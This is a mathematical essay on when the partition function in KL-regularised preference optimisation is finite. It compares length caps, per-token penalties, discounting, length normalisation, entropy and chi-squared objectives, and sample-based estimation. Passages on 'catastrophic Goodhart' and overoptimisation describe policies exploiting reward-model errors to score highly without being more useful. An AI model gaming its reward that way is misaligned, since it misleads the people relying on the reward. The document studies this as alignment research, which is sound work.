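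Neither kind of penalty would solve the problem in the worked example. With L = 1,000 and 0.002 points per token, subtracting one point from every cut-off response reduces their share from about half to 0.004%. The finished responses still crowd below the cap, with a mean length of 900. DAPO's soft penalty costs 1/4,096 of a point per token, or about 0.00024, which is an eighth of what each token earns. The optimal length would still depend on the cap. (DAPO itself has no KL penalty, so the formula for π* does not describe its optimal policy.)

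### The case for relying on a cap

The argument for a cap is that every deployed system has one. Even *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, which raised the problem, acknowledges that no model can generate an infinitely long string. On this view, the infinite sum describes a situation that never occurs. If a service stops every response at 4,000 tokens, the optimal policy for L = 4,000 is the correct solution for that service, even if that policy's responses average 3,900 tokens.

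Even when a length cap makes the partition function finite, very rare responses can supply most of the sum. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about heavy-tailed rewards. A finite context window allows only finitely many inputs, so the reward is bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They call it "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. In the worked example, Z_L is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at L = 4,000. Responses of more than 3,900 tokens supply 63% of this total, but the reference model would write one only about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so the optimal policy depends mainly on the rewards of responses that nobody has seen.

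A further difficulty for DPO is that its loss does not depend on the cap L. The finish-only convention divides a policy's probability of each response by its probability of finishing within L tokens. This divisor is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, both for the policy in training and for the reference model. If no response in the data exceeds 900 tokens, a given policy has the same loss for L = 1,000 and L = 4,000, although the optimal policies for those caps have mean lengths of 900 and 3,900 tokens.

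## Limiting how reward grows with length

Instead of capping length, one can keep every response and limit the reward for long ones. Malladi's condition in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, that "the reward decays with length", is sufficient but stronger than necessary. In the one-state model with a stopping probability of 0.01 and β = 0.1, if each token adds 0.0005 to the reward, the total reward grows without bound as length increases, yet Z is finite.

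### Four sufficient assumptions

The table lists four assumptions that make Z finite, from strongest to weakest. Each must hold for every response of length n, since a limit on the average reward at each length is not enough.

| Assumption | Condition | Needs a geometric length tail? |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | The highest reward at each length falls as n grows | No |
| Upper limit | r ≤ R | No |
| Slower than linear | r ≤ h(n), where h(n)/n tends to zero | Yes |
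| Linear, below the threshold | r ≤ R + cn, where c/β < log(1/a) | Yes |

A reference model has a geometric length tail if P_ref(n) is at most C·aⁿ for some constant C and some a below 1. Transformers that meet the conditions of the termination theorem have such a tail.

Each assumption implies the next. A reward that falls with length is bounded above by its highest value at the shortest length. A reward that is bounded above grows more slowly than linearly, and a reward that grows more slowly than linearly eventually stays below any line with positive slope.

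Without the tail condition, the third assumption does not guarantee that Z is finite. Under the softplus network, whose length probabilities fall only as 1/n², even a reward proportional to log(n + 1) can make Z infinite. With a geometric tail, h(n)/β is eventually less than half of n log(1/a) for every β. The terms of Z are then at most C·a^(n/2), so their sum is finite. The fourth assumption depends on β, because halving β halves the steepest slope it allows.

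Suppose the reward is 0.05√n in the one-state model with β = 0.1. This reward has no upper limit, reaching 5 points at 10,000 tokens and 50 at a million. Z is still finite, at about 4,460, and the optimal policy's responses average about 770 tokens.

"Decay" could also mean that each token adds less reward than the one before. If token t adds 1/t, the total reward grows like log n, which satisfies the third assumption. If the token rewards shrink geometrically, the total is bounded.

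### A penalty for each token

The most direct method is to subtract a fixed amount α for every token. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add this penalty to the usual objective:

E[r(x,y) − α|y|] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the original problem with r − α|y| in place of r, so the same derivation gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − α|y|)/β) / Z_α(x)

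where Z_α(x) is the sum of the numerators. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_α(x) + α|y|

The log Z_α terms cancel in the difference between two rewards, but the length terms remain, so the argument of σ in the DPO loss gains the term α|y_w| − α|y_l|. Park and colleagues state no condition on Z_α, but the derivation is valid only if Z_α is finite.

In the running example, the reward is 0.002 per token in the one-state model. The penalty reduces this to 0.002 − α. Z is finite only if the reduced reward is below the threshold of 0.001005, so α must be above about 0.000995.

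| Penalty per token, α | Net reward per token | Z | Mean length of optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | infinite | no optimal policy |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 201 | 19,867 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 1.995 | 198.5 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | −0.008 | 0.107 | 11.6 |

A penalty just above the minimum guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but that policy's responses are about 200 times as long as the reference model's. Choosing α requires knowing how fast the reward grows with length. If the reward is at most R + c|y|, any α of at least c keeps the net reward at or below R, so Z is finite for every reference model. No α is large enough if the reward grows with the square of the length.

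The extra term also gives more weight in training to pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's loss from 0.693 to 0.313 and the weight of its gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the loss rises to 1.313 and the weight to 0.73.

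Park and colleagues tested the method on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using a dialogue dataset and a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Penalties of 0.01 for dialogue and 0.05 for summaries kept lengths close to those of the model before DPO.

GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. At a given β, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, but it allowed a smaller β without making answers longer. Penalised models with a small β matched the average length of unpenalised models with β = 0.5, and had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

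In their measurements, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on answers that the trained models wrote. A slope estimated from preference data may therefore be far too low for longer responses, which matters for the choice of α.

The method penalises useful tokens as much as padding. At α = 0.01, a proof that needs 500 extra tokens loses 5 points of reward. Its penalised reward then equals a shorter answer's only if the judge would prefer the proof 99.3% of the time. At α = 0.001, the required preference rate is 62%.

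Length penalties can also destabilise reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) subtracted a fixed amount per token from a learned reward on three datasets. On two of them, the reward failed to rise during training. On the third, responses averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the unpenalised one. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may stop early to avoid the accumulating penalty instead of solving the problem.

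Some developers soften the penalty for hard questions. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one penalty that is more lenient on longer responses and another that applies when a response exceeds the token budget for a simple question. With either penalty, Z is finite if the underlying reward has an upper limit, as a reward for correct answers does, but it may be infinite if the reward grows linearly with length. In the running example, a penalty proportional to √n leaves Z infinite whatever its coefficient, because the linear reward eventually outgrows it.

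### Discounting later rewards

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the reward for token t counts γᵗ⁻¹ times its value. If no token earns more than r_max, which is zero or more, the total is at most

r_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1 − γ)

so Z is at most exp(r_max/(β(1 − γ))). The second assumption in the table holds, and the reference model needs no geometric tail.

With 0.002 points per token and γ = 0.99, the total reward never reaches 0.2 points. Z is about 3.2, and the optimal policy's responses average about 152 tokens. With γ = 0.999, the limit on total reward rises to 2 points and the average response length to about 740 tokens.

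This version leaves the KL penalty as it was. A discounted form of DPO applies the discount to both parts. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, call their method D²PO. They multiply each token's log-ratio by γᵗ, counting the first token as t = 0, and then add over the response. Their implicit reward is therefore

Σ_t γᵗ β log( π_θ(y_t|x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t|x, earlier tokens) )

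A short derivation shows why the normalising terms still cancel. Let V(s) be the best discounted objective from prefix s onwards, with value zero after the stop token. It satisfies

V(s) = β log Σ_v π_ref(v|s) exp((r(s,v) + γV(sv))/β)

where v can be the stop token. Changing the values on the right by at most δ changes the left by at most γδ. If the token rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, repeated substitution therefore converges to a single bounded solution, even without a length limit. The undiscounted recursion offers no such guarantee.

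At each step, β times the optimal policy's log-ratio is r(s,v) + γV(sv) − V(s). If we multiply this by γᵗ and sum over the response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the discounted reward minus V at the start. The starting value is the same for both responses in a preference pair, so it cancels too.

Shao and colleagues obtained their best results with γ = 0.98. At this value, the weights add up to at most 50, with a weight of about 0.13 for token 100 and 0.00004 for token 500. So if two proofs differ only in a mistake near token 500, the loss hardly depends on which one the judge preferred. Shao and colleagues also tried weights that fall as a power of t, which shrink much more slowly. With these weights, responses were 3% longer on one benchmark and 14% longer on another.

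A different approach discounts a single reward for the whole answer. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a correct answer γᴷ points, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and an incorrect answer none. This reward never exceeds 1, so Z would be finite without the discount. The purpose of the discount is to favour shorter correct answers. In their theoretical model, which discounts every step, the expected reward for γ close to 1 is approximately

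p (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the mean length of correct answers. Accuracy decides first, and length separates policies that are equally accurate.

In tests by Ayoub and colleagues, the average length of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to school mathematics problems fell from 218 to 170 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, answers to problems from the AIME 2025 competition fell from 1,264 to 800 tokens, while accuracy rose from 14.0% to 19.3%. Phi-4's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.7%. They chose each γ so that accuracy in training was no lower than without a discount, which makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely. When they varied γ for a smaller model, strong discounts reduced accuracy.

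They also replace the reference model with the current policy at intervals. If each round reached its optimum, k rounds would give a policy proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β), as if β were k times smaller. Z would stay finite for a reward that never exceeds 1, but with a reward of 0.0005 per token in the one-state model, the third round would have no optimal policy.

### Dividing by length

*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* makes the case for a third method. It starts from the assumption, already mentioned, that a judge model's score is the length times an average score per token, r*. Malladi takes r* as the quantity worth maximising. Setting r* equal to log π(y|x)/|y| and using it in the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss

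−E[ log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l| ) ]

Malladi calls the derivation "hand-wavy" and admits working backwards from the result. The weakest step is applying the Bradley-Terry formula to r*, because the judge's choices follow the full score, |y| r*. Malladi acknowledges that nothing guarantees that this step is valid.

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and found that longer answers tended to receive higher rewards. The correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogue. These correlations are strong, but they do not establish that reward grows linearly with length, and the answers had at most 256 tokens. A reward model trained to judge harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless. Dividing that model's reward by length would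 correct for a bias towards long answers that it does not have.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning raised the average answer to general questions from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and peaked at a target length. These models beat the original model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while models trained with the learned rewards did so in 58%, 58% and 63%.

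Dividing the reward itself by length makes Z finite for rewards that grow at most linearly with length. If r is at most R + c|y|, with R at least zero, then r/|y| is at most R + c for every response of one token or more. In the running example, every response would score 0.002, so the optimal policy would be the reference model.

Dividing reward by length gives a response no credit for being longer, even when the extra length is useful. A 1,000-token proof worth 2 points scores 0.002 after division, while a ten-token remark worth 0.05 points scores 0.005. Division also favours long answers when rewards are negative, since −1 spread over 1,000 tokens is only −0.001 per token.

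Malladi's loss instead divides log-probabilities by response length and omits the reference model. It closely resembles SimPO, the method that prompted the post. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) as the implicit reward and requires the preferred response's reward to be higher by a fixed margin. The paper measures quality by the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline. For a model based on Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. Without the division by length, SimPO's score fell to 11.9% and its answers became long and repetitive.

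Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's, although they were shorter for one model. Dividing the reward by length removes a reason for the loss to favour longer answers, but it does not set a target length.

### Whether discounting leads to the length penalty

Malladi also remarks in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that discounting future rewards would lead to the objective of Park and colleagues. This is wrong as a general claim. Discounting the token rewards and the KL penalty in DPO gives D²PO, whose loss contains weights γᵗ but no term proportional to length.

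The two methods can agree approximately when the only reward is R, given at the end of the response. If n(1 − γ) is small, γⁿR is close to R − (1 − γ)Rn, which is R minus a penalty of (1 − γ)R per token. This penalty depends on R, whereas Park and colleagues use the same α for every response. The table compares γ = 0.999 with α = 0.001.

| Final reward | Length | After discounting | After the penalty |
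|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.905 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.050 | −2 |
| −1 | 100 | −0.905 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 3,000 | −0.050 | −4 |

Discounting and a per-token penalty give almost the same results for good answers of moderate length. Among bad answers, discounting favours long ones over short ones, while the penalty does the opposite. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small per-token penalty as equivalent to discounting, but they do so for rewards of 0 or 1, where this reversal cannot occur.

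Discounting the terms of the partition function, rather than the rewards, is exactly equivalent to a length penalty. Multiplying the term for each response of length n by γⁿ is the same as subtracting β log(1/γ) from the response's reward for each token. With β = 0.1, a penalty of α = 0.001 per token corresponds to γ = 0.990.

### Objectives without a reference model

Omitting the reference model changes the partition function more than any of these adjustments. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connect SimPO to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

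E[r(x,y)] + α′H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), and α′ is its weight. The algebra follows the DPO derivation and gives

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/α′) / Z′(x), with Z′(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x,y)/α′)

The terms of Z′ lack the reference probabilities that keep Z finite when the reward is bounded above. If the reward never falls below −B, every term is at least exp(−B/α′), so the sum over infinitely many responses is infinite. Z′ is therefore infinite for any reward that is bounded below, including one that is zero for all responses.

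Decay is now necessary, and it must be steep. Let V again be the number of tokens other than the stop token. If the reward falls by d per token, the contribution of all responses of length n to Z′ is

Vⁿ exp(−dn/α′) = exp(n(log V − d/α′))

so Z′ is finite only if d is greater than α′ log V. With 100,000 tokens and α′ = 1, the reward must fall by more than 11.5 points for every token. Otherwise random text has the advantage, because each uniformly random token adds log V to the entropy.

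In Appendix E.1, Çağatan and Akgün call π* a valid distribution without checking that Z′ is finite. They also carry over Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, which says that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form α′ log π. Without a length cap, this is false for every reward that is bounded below. Infinitely many probabilities that sum to one must come arbitrarily close to zero, so α′ log π has no lower bound, whereas a reward that is bounded below stays so when a constant is added. With a length cap, both the formula for π* and the theorem are correct.

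The cancellation of Z′ gives a loss based on log π without division by length. Çağatan and Akgün say plainly that they add the division and the margin afterwards, for practical reasons. The division does more than they claim for it. Setting (β/|y|) log π equal to r + k, where k is a constant that leaves preferences unchanged, gives

π(y|x) = exp(|y|(r(x,y) + k)/β)

The constant now acts like a reward per token. If r has an upper limit, a sufficiently negative k makes the sum over all responses finite, which no constant can do in DPO. For example, if all responses of at least one token have the same reward, some k gives each response of length n probability 1/(2V)ⁿ. There are Vⁿ such responses, so their combined probability is 1/2ⁿ, and the total over all lengths is one. This policy fits the length-normalised preferences, but it does not maximise the entropy objective, which still has no maximum.

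Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Here too they divided the entropy term by length, because otherwise a response could increase it just by being longer. After this division the average bonus is at most α′ log V + 2α′, whatever the length.

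The entropy runs soon overoptimised at a learning rate that was stable with a KL penalty, gaining reward without producing better summaries. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but it did equally well without the entropy term. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point at any setting tried. With the sign of the entropy term reversed, so that training reduced entropy, the smallest model trained well at the higher rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did not.

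An infinite sum cannot explain these failures, because the experiments limited responses to 53 tokens. Çağatan and Akgün offer another explanation. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back, whereas the entropy term gives a response more reward as its probability falls. The results come from one task and one run per setting, so the differences between model sizes may partly be due to chance.

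### Comparisons on chat and mathematics

The reference model also seems to matter when the training data come from other models. When Shao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on other models' answers, SimPO scored 0.8% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 40.3%. When the training answers came from the model itself, SimPO scored 50.3%, DPO 47.6% and D²PO 53.5%.

Scores of this kind say little about tasks that need longer answers. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a somewhat better test because solving them usually takes several written steps. Meng and colleagues give these percentages of correct answers:

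| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with length penalty | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 |

The length penalty scored lower than ordinary DPO for three of the four models, and SimPO scored lower than DPO for two. DPO also lowered every score, so limits on length cannot be the only cause. Meng and colleagues suggest the choice of training data, the training settings or a mismatch in prompt format as possible causes.

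Results in the later comparison by Shao and colleagues also vary by model. Llama 3 8B fell from 78.5% to 70.5% with DPO, 72.0% with D²PO and 57.5% with SimPO. All three methods slightly improved Gemma 2 9B, from 87.4% to between 88.2% and 88.9%. A discount that gives almost no weight to token 500 may do little harm on problems whose solutions take a few hundred tokens, but these tests do not measure its effect on answers of several thousand tokens.

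## Measuring reward tails and estimating the partition function from samples

The partition function is an average under the reference model, Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)], so it depends only on how often the reference model's responses receive each reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that this average is the moment generating function of the reward, evaluated at 1/β. One can try to learn about it by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them.

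### Heavy-tailed rewards

Raising β sometimes makes an infinite Z finite. In the one-state model with a stopping probability of 0.01, a reward of 0.002 per token gives an infinite Z at β = 0.1 but a finite one at β = 0.2. If the reward is heavy-tailed, however, Z is infinite at every β. This happens, for example, with a reward proportional to length under the softplus network from an earlier section.

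Kwa and colleagues show how little KL divergence a policy needs in order to exploit such a reward. Their Theorem 1 states that if the reference distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence as small as we like. The proof is a construction:

1. Choose a gain c and a much larger threshold t. Let F(t) be the reference probability of a reward above t.
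2. Raise that probability to c/t by multiplying the probability of every reward above t by the same factor. Scale down all the others to compensate.
3. Rewards above t average more than t, so they now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean.
4. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/F(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the bound in step 4 tends to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at least c. With a light tail such as F(t) = exp(−t), log(1/F(t)) equals t, and the KL divergence tends to c rather than zero.

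The table compares a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, with a light tail, exp(−t), for c = 10. The mean reward rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and 10 with the light tail, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

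Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models by changing the probabilities of responses rather than rewards. It multiplies the probability of every response whose reward exceeds t by one factor and that of every other response by another. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions is the same over responses as over rewards. The next-token probabilities of the new distribution define a policy. This policy's objective exceeds the reference model's by at least about c, minus a penalty that tends to zero. Since c is arbitrary, the objective has no maximum at any β, as the variational formula also implies.

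Kwa and colleagues mainly study rewards that contain errors, and write the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, a policy can earn an enormous reward from a few vastly overrated responses while being no more useful than the reference model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that these are only some of the policies that achieve high reward, and that training on the penalised objective would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

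### What light tails guarantee

Theorem 2 gives the contrast. If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and the gain over the reference model vanishes as the KL divergence goes to zero. The second variational formula from the section on the derivation gives a short proof of the limit. For any positive s at which E_ref[exp(s·r)] is finite,

E_π[r] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(s·r)]) / s

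A light-tailed reward has such an s by definition.

Z can be infinite at the β in use even when the reward is light-tailed. In the one-state model, the reward of 0.002 per token is light-tailed, but Z is finite only for β above 0.199. Theorem 4 assumes that utility and error are independent and light-tailed and that utility has no upper limit, and concludes that the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as β tends to zero. It also implicitly assumes that an optimal policy exists at every β, which is true for normally distributed rewards but not for rewards with an exponential tail. The theorem therefore needs the stronger assumption that Z is finite for every β.

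### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama text both looked approximately normal, which would make them light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly the largest values thin out, was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text because a chat model is a more realistic reference model than one that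 produces random tokens.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for them directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best string it found had a reward of only 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead give only responses in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's by reward. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so better ones may exist.

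These results are good evidence that ordinary rewards are not extremely heavy-tailed, but they are weak evidence about Z. Suppose rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy's rewards are then centred 10 standard deviations above the reference mean. The reference model produces a reward that high about once in 10²³ responses, whereas the best of 30,000 samples is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean.

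The tests also leave out the effect of length. The random sequences were all 1,024 tokens long, and the generated ones had at most 133 tokens. With a reward of 0.002 per token, every random sequence would score 2.048, so that sample would have no tail, and the generated sequences would score at most 0.266. Neither sample would reveal a problem, although Z is infinite at β = 0.1 in the one-state model. A test for this problem needs responses that run until the model stops, including the rare very long ones, and has to compare rewards across lengths.

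In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about ordinary text. They write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts the models were built for. They therefore had to create heavy tails to study them, for example by raising rewards to the eighth power while keeping their sign.

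They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to write sequences of up to 512 tokens that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored highly, even when the text was nonsense. With a KL penalty, the sample average of exp(t·r) grew faster with t than it would for a normal distribution. This indicates a heavier-than-normal tail over the range the samples covered. It does not establish a heavy tail in the sense used here, because an average over finitely many samples is finite for every t. The rewards also came from the trained policy, whereas Z depends on rewards under the reference model.

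### A chi-squared penalty

A different penalty can remove the need for a finite average of exp(r/β). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

It squares the probability ratio where the KL divergence takes a logarithm, so making a rare response common costs far more. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in mean reward over the reference model is at most √(2χ² · Var_ref(r)), where Var_ref(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference model. Subtracting βχ² and maximising over χ² shows that no policy can have an objective above

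E_ref[r] + Var_ref(r)/(2β)

This bound is finite whenever the average of r² is finite. A reward tail of 1/t³ satisfies this condition, even though it makes Z infinite at every β.

The optimal policy also has a different form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, r(y) − t)/β

where the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy's probabilities now grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the one-state model with 0.002 points per token and β = 0.1, the KL penalty leaves no optimal policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy has a mean length of 268 tokens. It gives zero probability to responses of fewer than 69 tokens, because their reward is below the threshold.

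Zero probabilities break the DPO derivation, which needs a formula for the reward of every response. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty to the chi-squared penalty. The reward then equals

r(y) = β [π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] + a constant

and the constant cancels between two responses, as β log Z does in DPO. Their method, χPO, makes this one change to the DPO loss and also clips extreme values. The bound on the objective still holds, since the extra penalty can only lower it.

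Their own aim is to stop a model from overfitting to limited preference data, and they assume that rewards lie between 0 and some R, so Z is finite anyway. The change still greatly reduces how far a policy can move. Up to constant factors, the optimal policy can multiply the probability of a response by at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

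Zhang and colleagues study the Rényi divergence, which becomes the KL divergence in the limit at order 1. At order 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence (defined without the factor ½). They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence, for any order above 1, also limits the gain in reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. At order 2, their formula for the best policy requires a finite second moment, as above.

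In their experiments, however, they subtract β times the Rényi divergence instead of setting a fixed limit, and this penalty does not guarantee an optimal policy. Consider a policy that always writes exactly n tokens and otherwise follows the reference model. All its Rényi divergences, including the KL divergence, equal log(1/P_ref(n)). In the one-state example, each extra token adds 0.002 to the reward and about 0.001 to the penalty, so the objective still has no maximum. The chi-squared penalty protects against this, but the logarithm in the Rényi divergence removes that protection.

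The Rényi penalty nevertheless helped in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and scored its responses with a stronger reward model. The scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

### Averaging over samples from the reference model

DPO does not need the value of Z because it compares two responses to the same prompt. A method that learns from one scored response at a time does need it, since nothing cancels. The obvious estimate comes from sampling N responses y₁, …, y_N from the reference model and averaging:

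Ẑ = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(r(yᵢ)/β)

On average this estimate is exactly right, and it converges to Z as N grows if Z is finite. Its typical error depends on the average of the square of exp(r/β). That square is exp(2r/β), which is exp(r/β′) with β′ = β/2. Writing Z_β for the partition function at penalty strength β, we get

(relative error)² = (Z_{β/2}/Z_β² − 1)/N

where the relative error is the standard deviation of Ẑ divided by Z. The variance is therefore finite only if the partition function is also finite at half the penalty strength.

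In the one-state model with a stopping probability of 0.01 and β = 0.1, Z is finite when the reward per token is below 0.001005, but the variance of its sample estimate is finite only when the reward is below half that value. The table gives the number of samples needed for a relative error of 10%.

| Reward per token, c | Z | Samples needed | Tail shape k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.43 | 23 | 0.30 |
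| 0.0004 | 1.66 | 78 | 0.40 |
| 0.0005 | 1.995 | 4,942 | 0.498 |
| 0.00051 | 2.04 | infinite variance | 0.507 |
| 0.0009 | 9.61 | infinite variance | 0.90 |
| 0.002 | infinite | no value to estimate | 1.99 |

At c = 0.0005, about 5,000 samples are enough. Raising the reward by 2% makes the variance infinite, although Z barely changes.

This jump exaggerates the practical difference. The last column gives a more gradual measure, the tail shape k, which *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends over checking only whether the variance is finite. It describes how slowly the tail of exp(r/β) decays, and in the one-state model k = (c/β) / (−log(1 − ε)). The variance is finite exactly when k < 1/2, and the mean is finite exactly when k < 1. Since k hardly changes between c = 0.0005 and c = 0.00051, samples of ordinary size behave much the same in both cases.

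One can estimate k by fitting a curve to the largest sampled values of exp(r/β). An estimate near or above 1 suggests that Z may be infinite. A low estimate is less informative because it reflects only the behaviour that appears in the sample. In the two-state model with a reward of 0.0002 per token, the true k is about 2. But if the model starts to repeat itself only once in a trillion tokens, practically every sample will consist of ordinary answers, and the estimate will be about 0.04.

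### Sample size when the variance is infinite

Averaging exp(r/β) is a case of importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to calculate averages under another. Here the reference model supplies the samples, and the other distribution is the optimal policy, because exp(r/β)/Z = π*/π_ref. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the required number of samples is roughly

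exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref))

This criterion can work even when the variance is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance depends on squared weights, so rare, very large weights can dominate it, while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights.

"Roughly" allows for a considerable factor. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the precise bound. If N = exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + s) for some s ≥ 0, the average size of the relative error is at most

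exp(−s/4) + 2 √P*( log(π*/π_ref) > KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + s/2 )

where P* is the probability under the optimal policy. At c = 0.00051, the KL divergence is 0.32, so the rough criterion gives between one and two samples. The precise bound guarantees an average error below 10% with about 410,000 samples. The true requirement may be much lower, but the bound proves that infinite variance does not make estimation impossible.

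With far fewer than exp(KL) samples, the estimate is usually too low because the sample misses the responses that contribute most of Z. For example, if rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.1, then Z is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Matrenok and colleagues calculate from the variance that a reasonable estimate would need about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt. The KL criterion lowers this to e⁵⁰, which is still infeasible. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of β log Z would typically be about 3 instead of 5. Inspecting the sample would not reveal the error, because the rewards would be consistent with a normal distribution.

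Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by changing the reward. They replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If the original rewards vary continuously, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

Z = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

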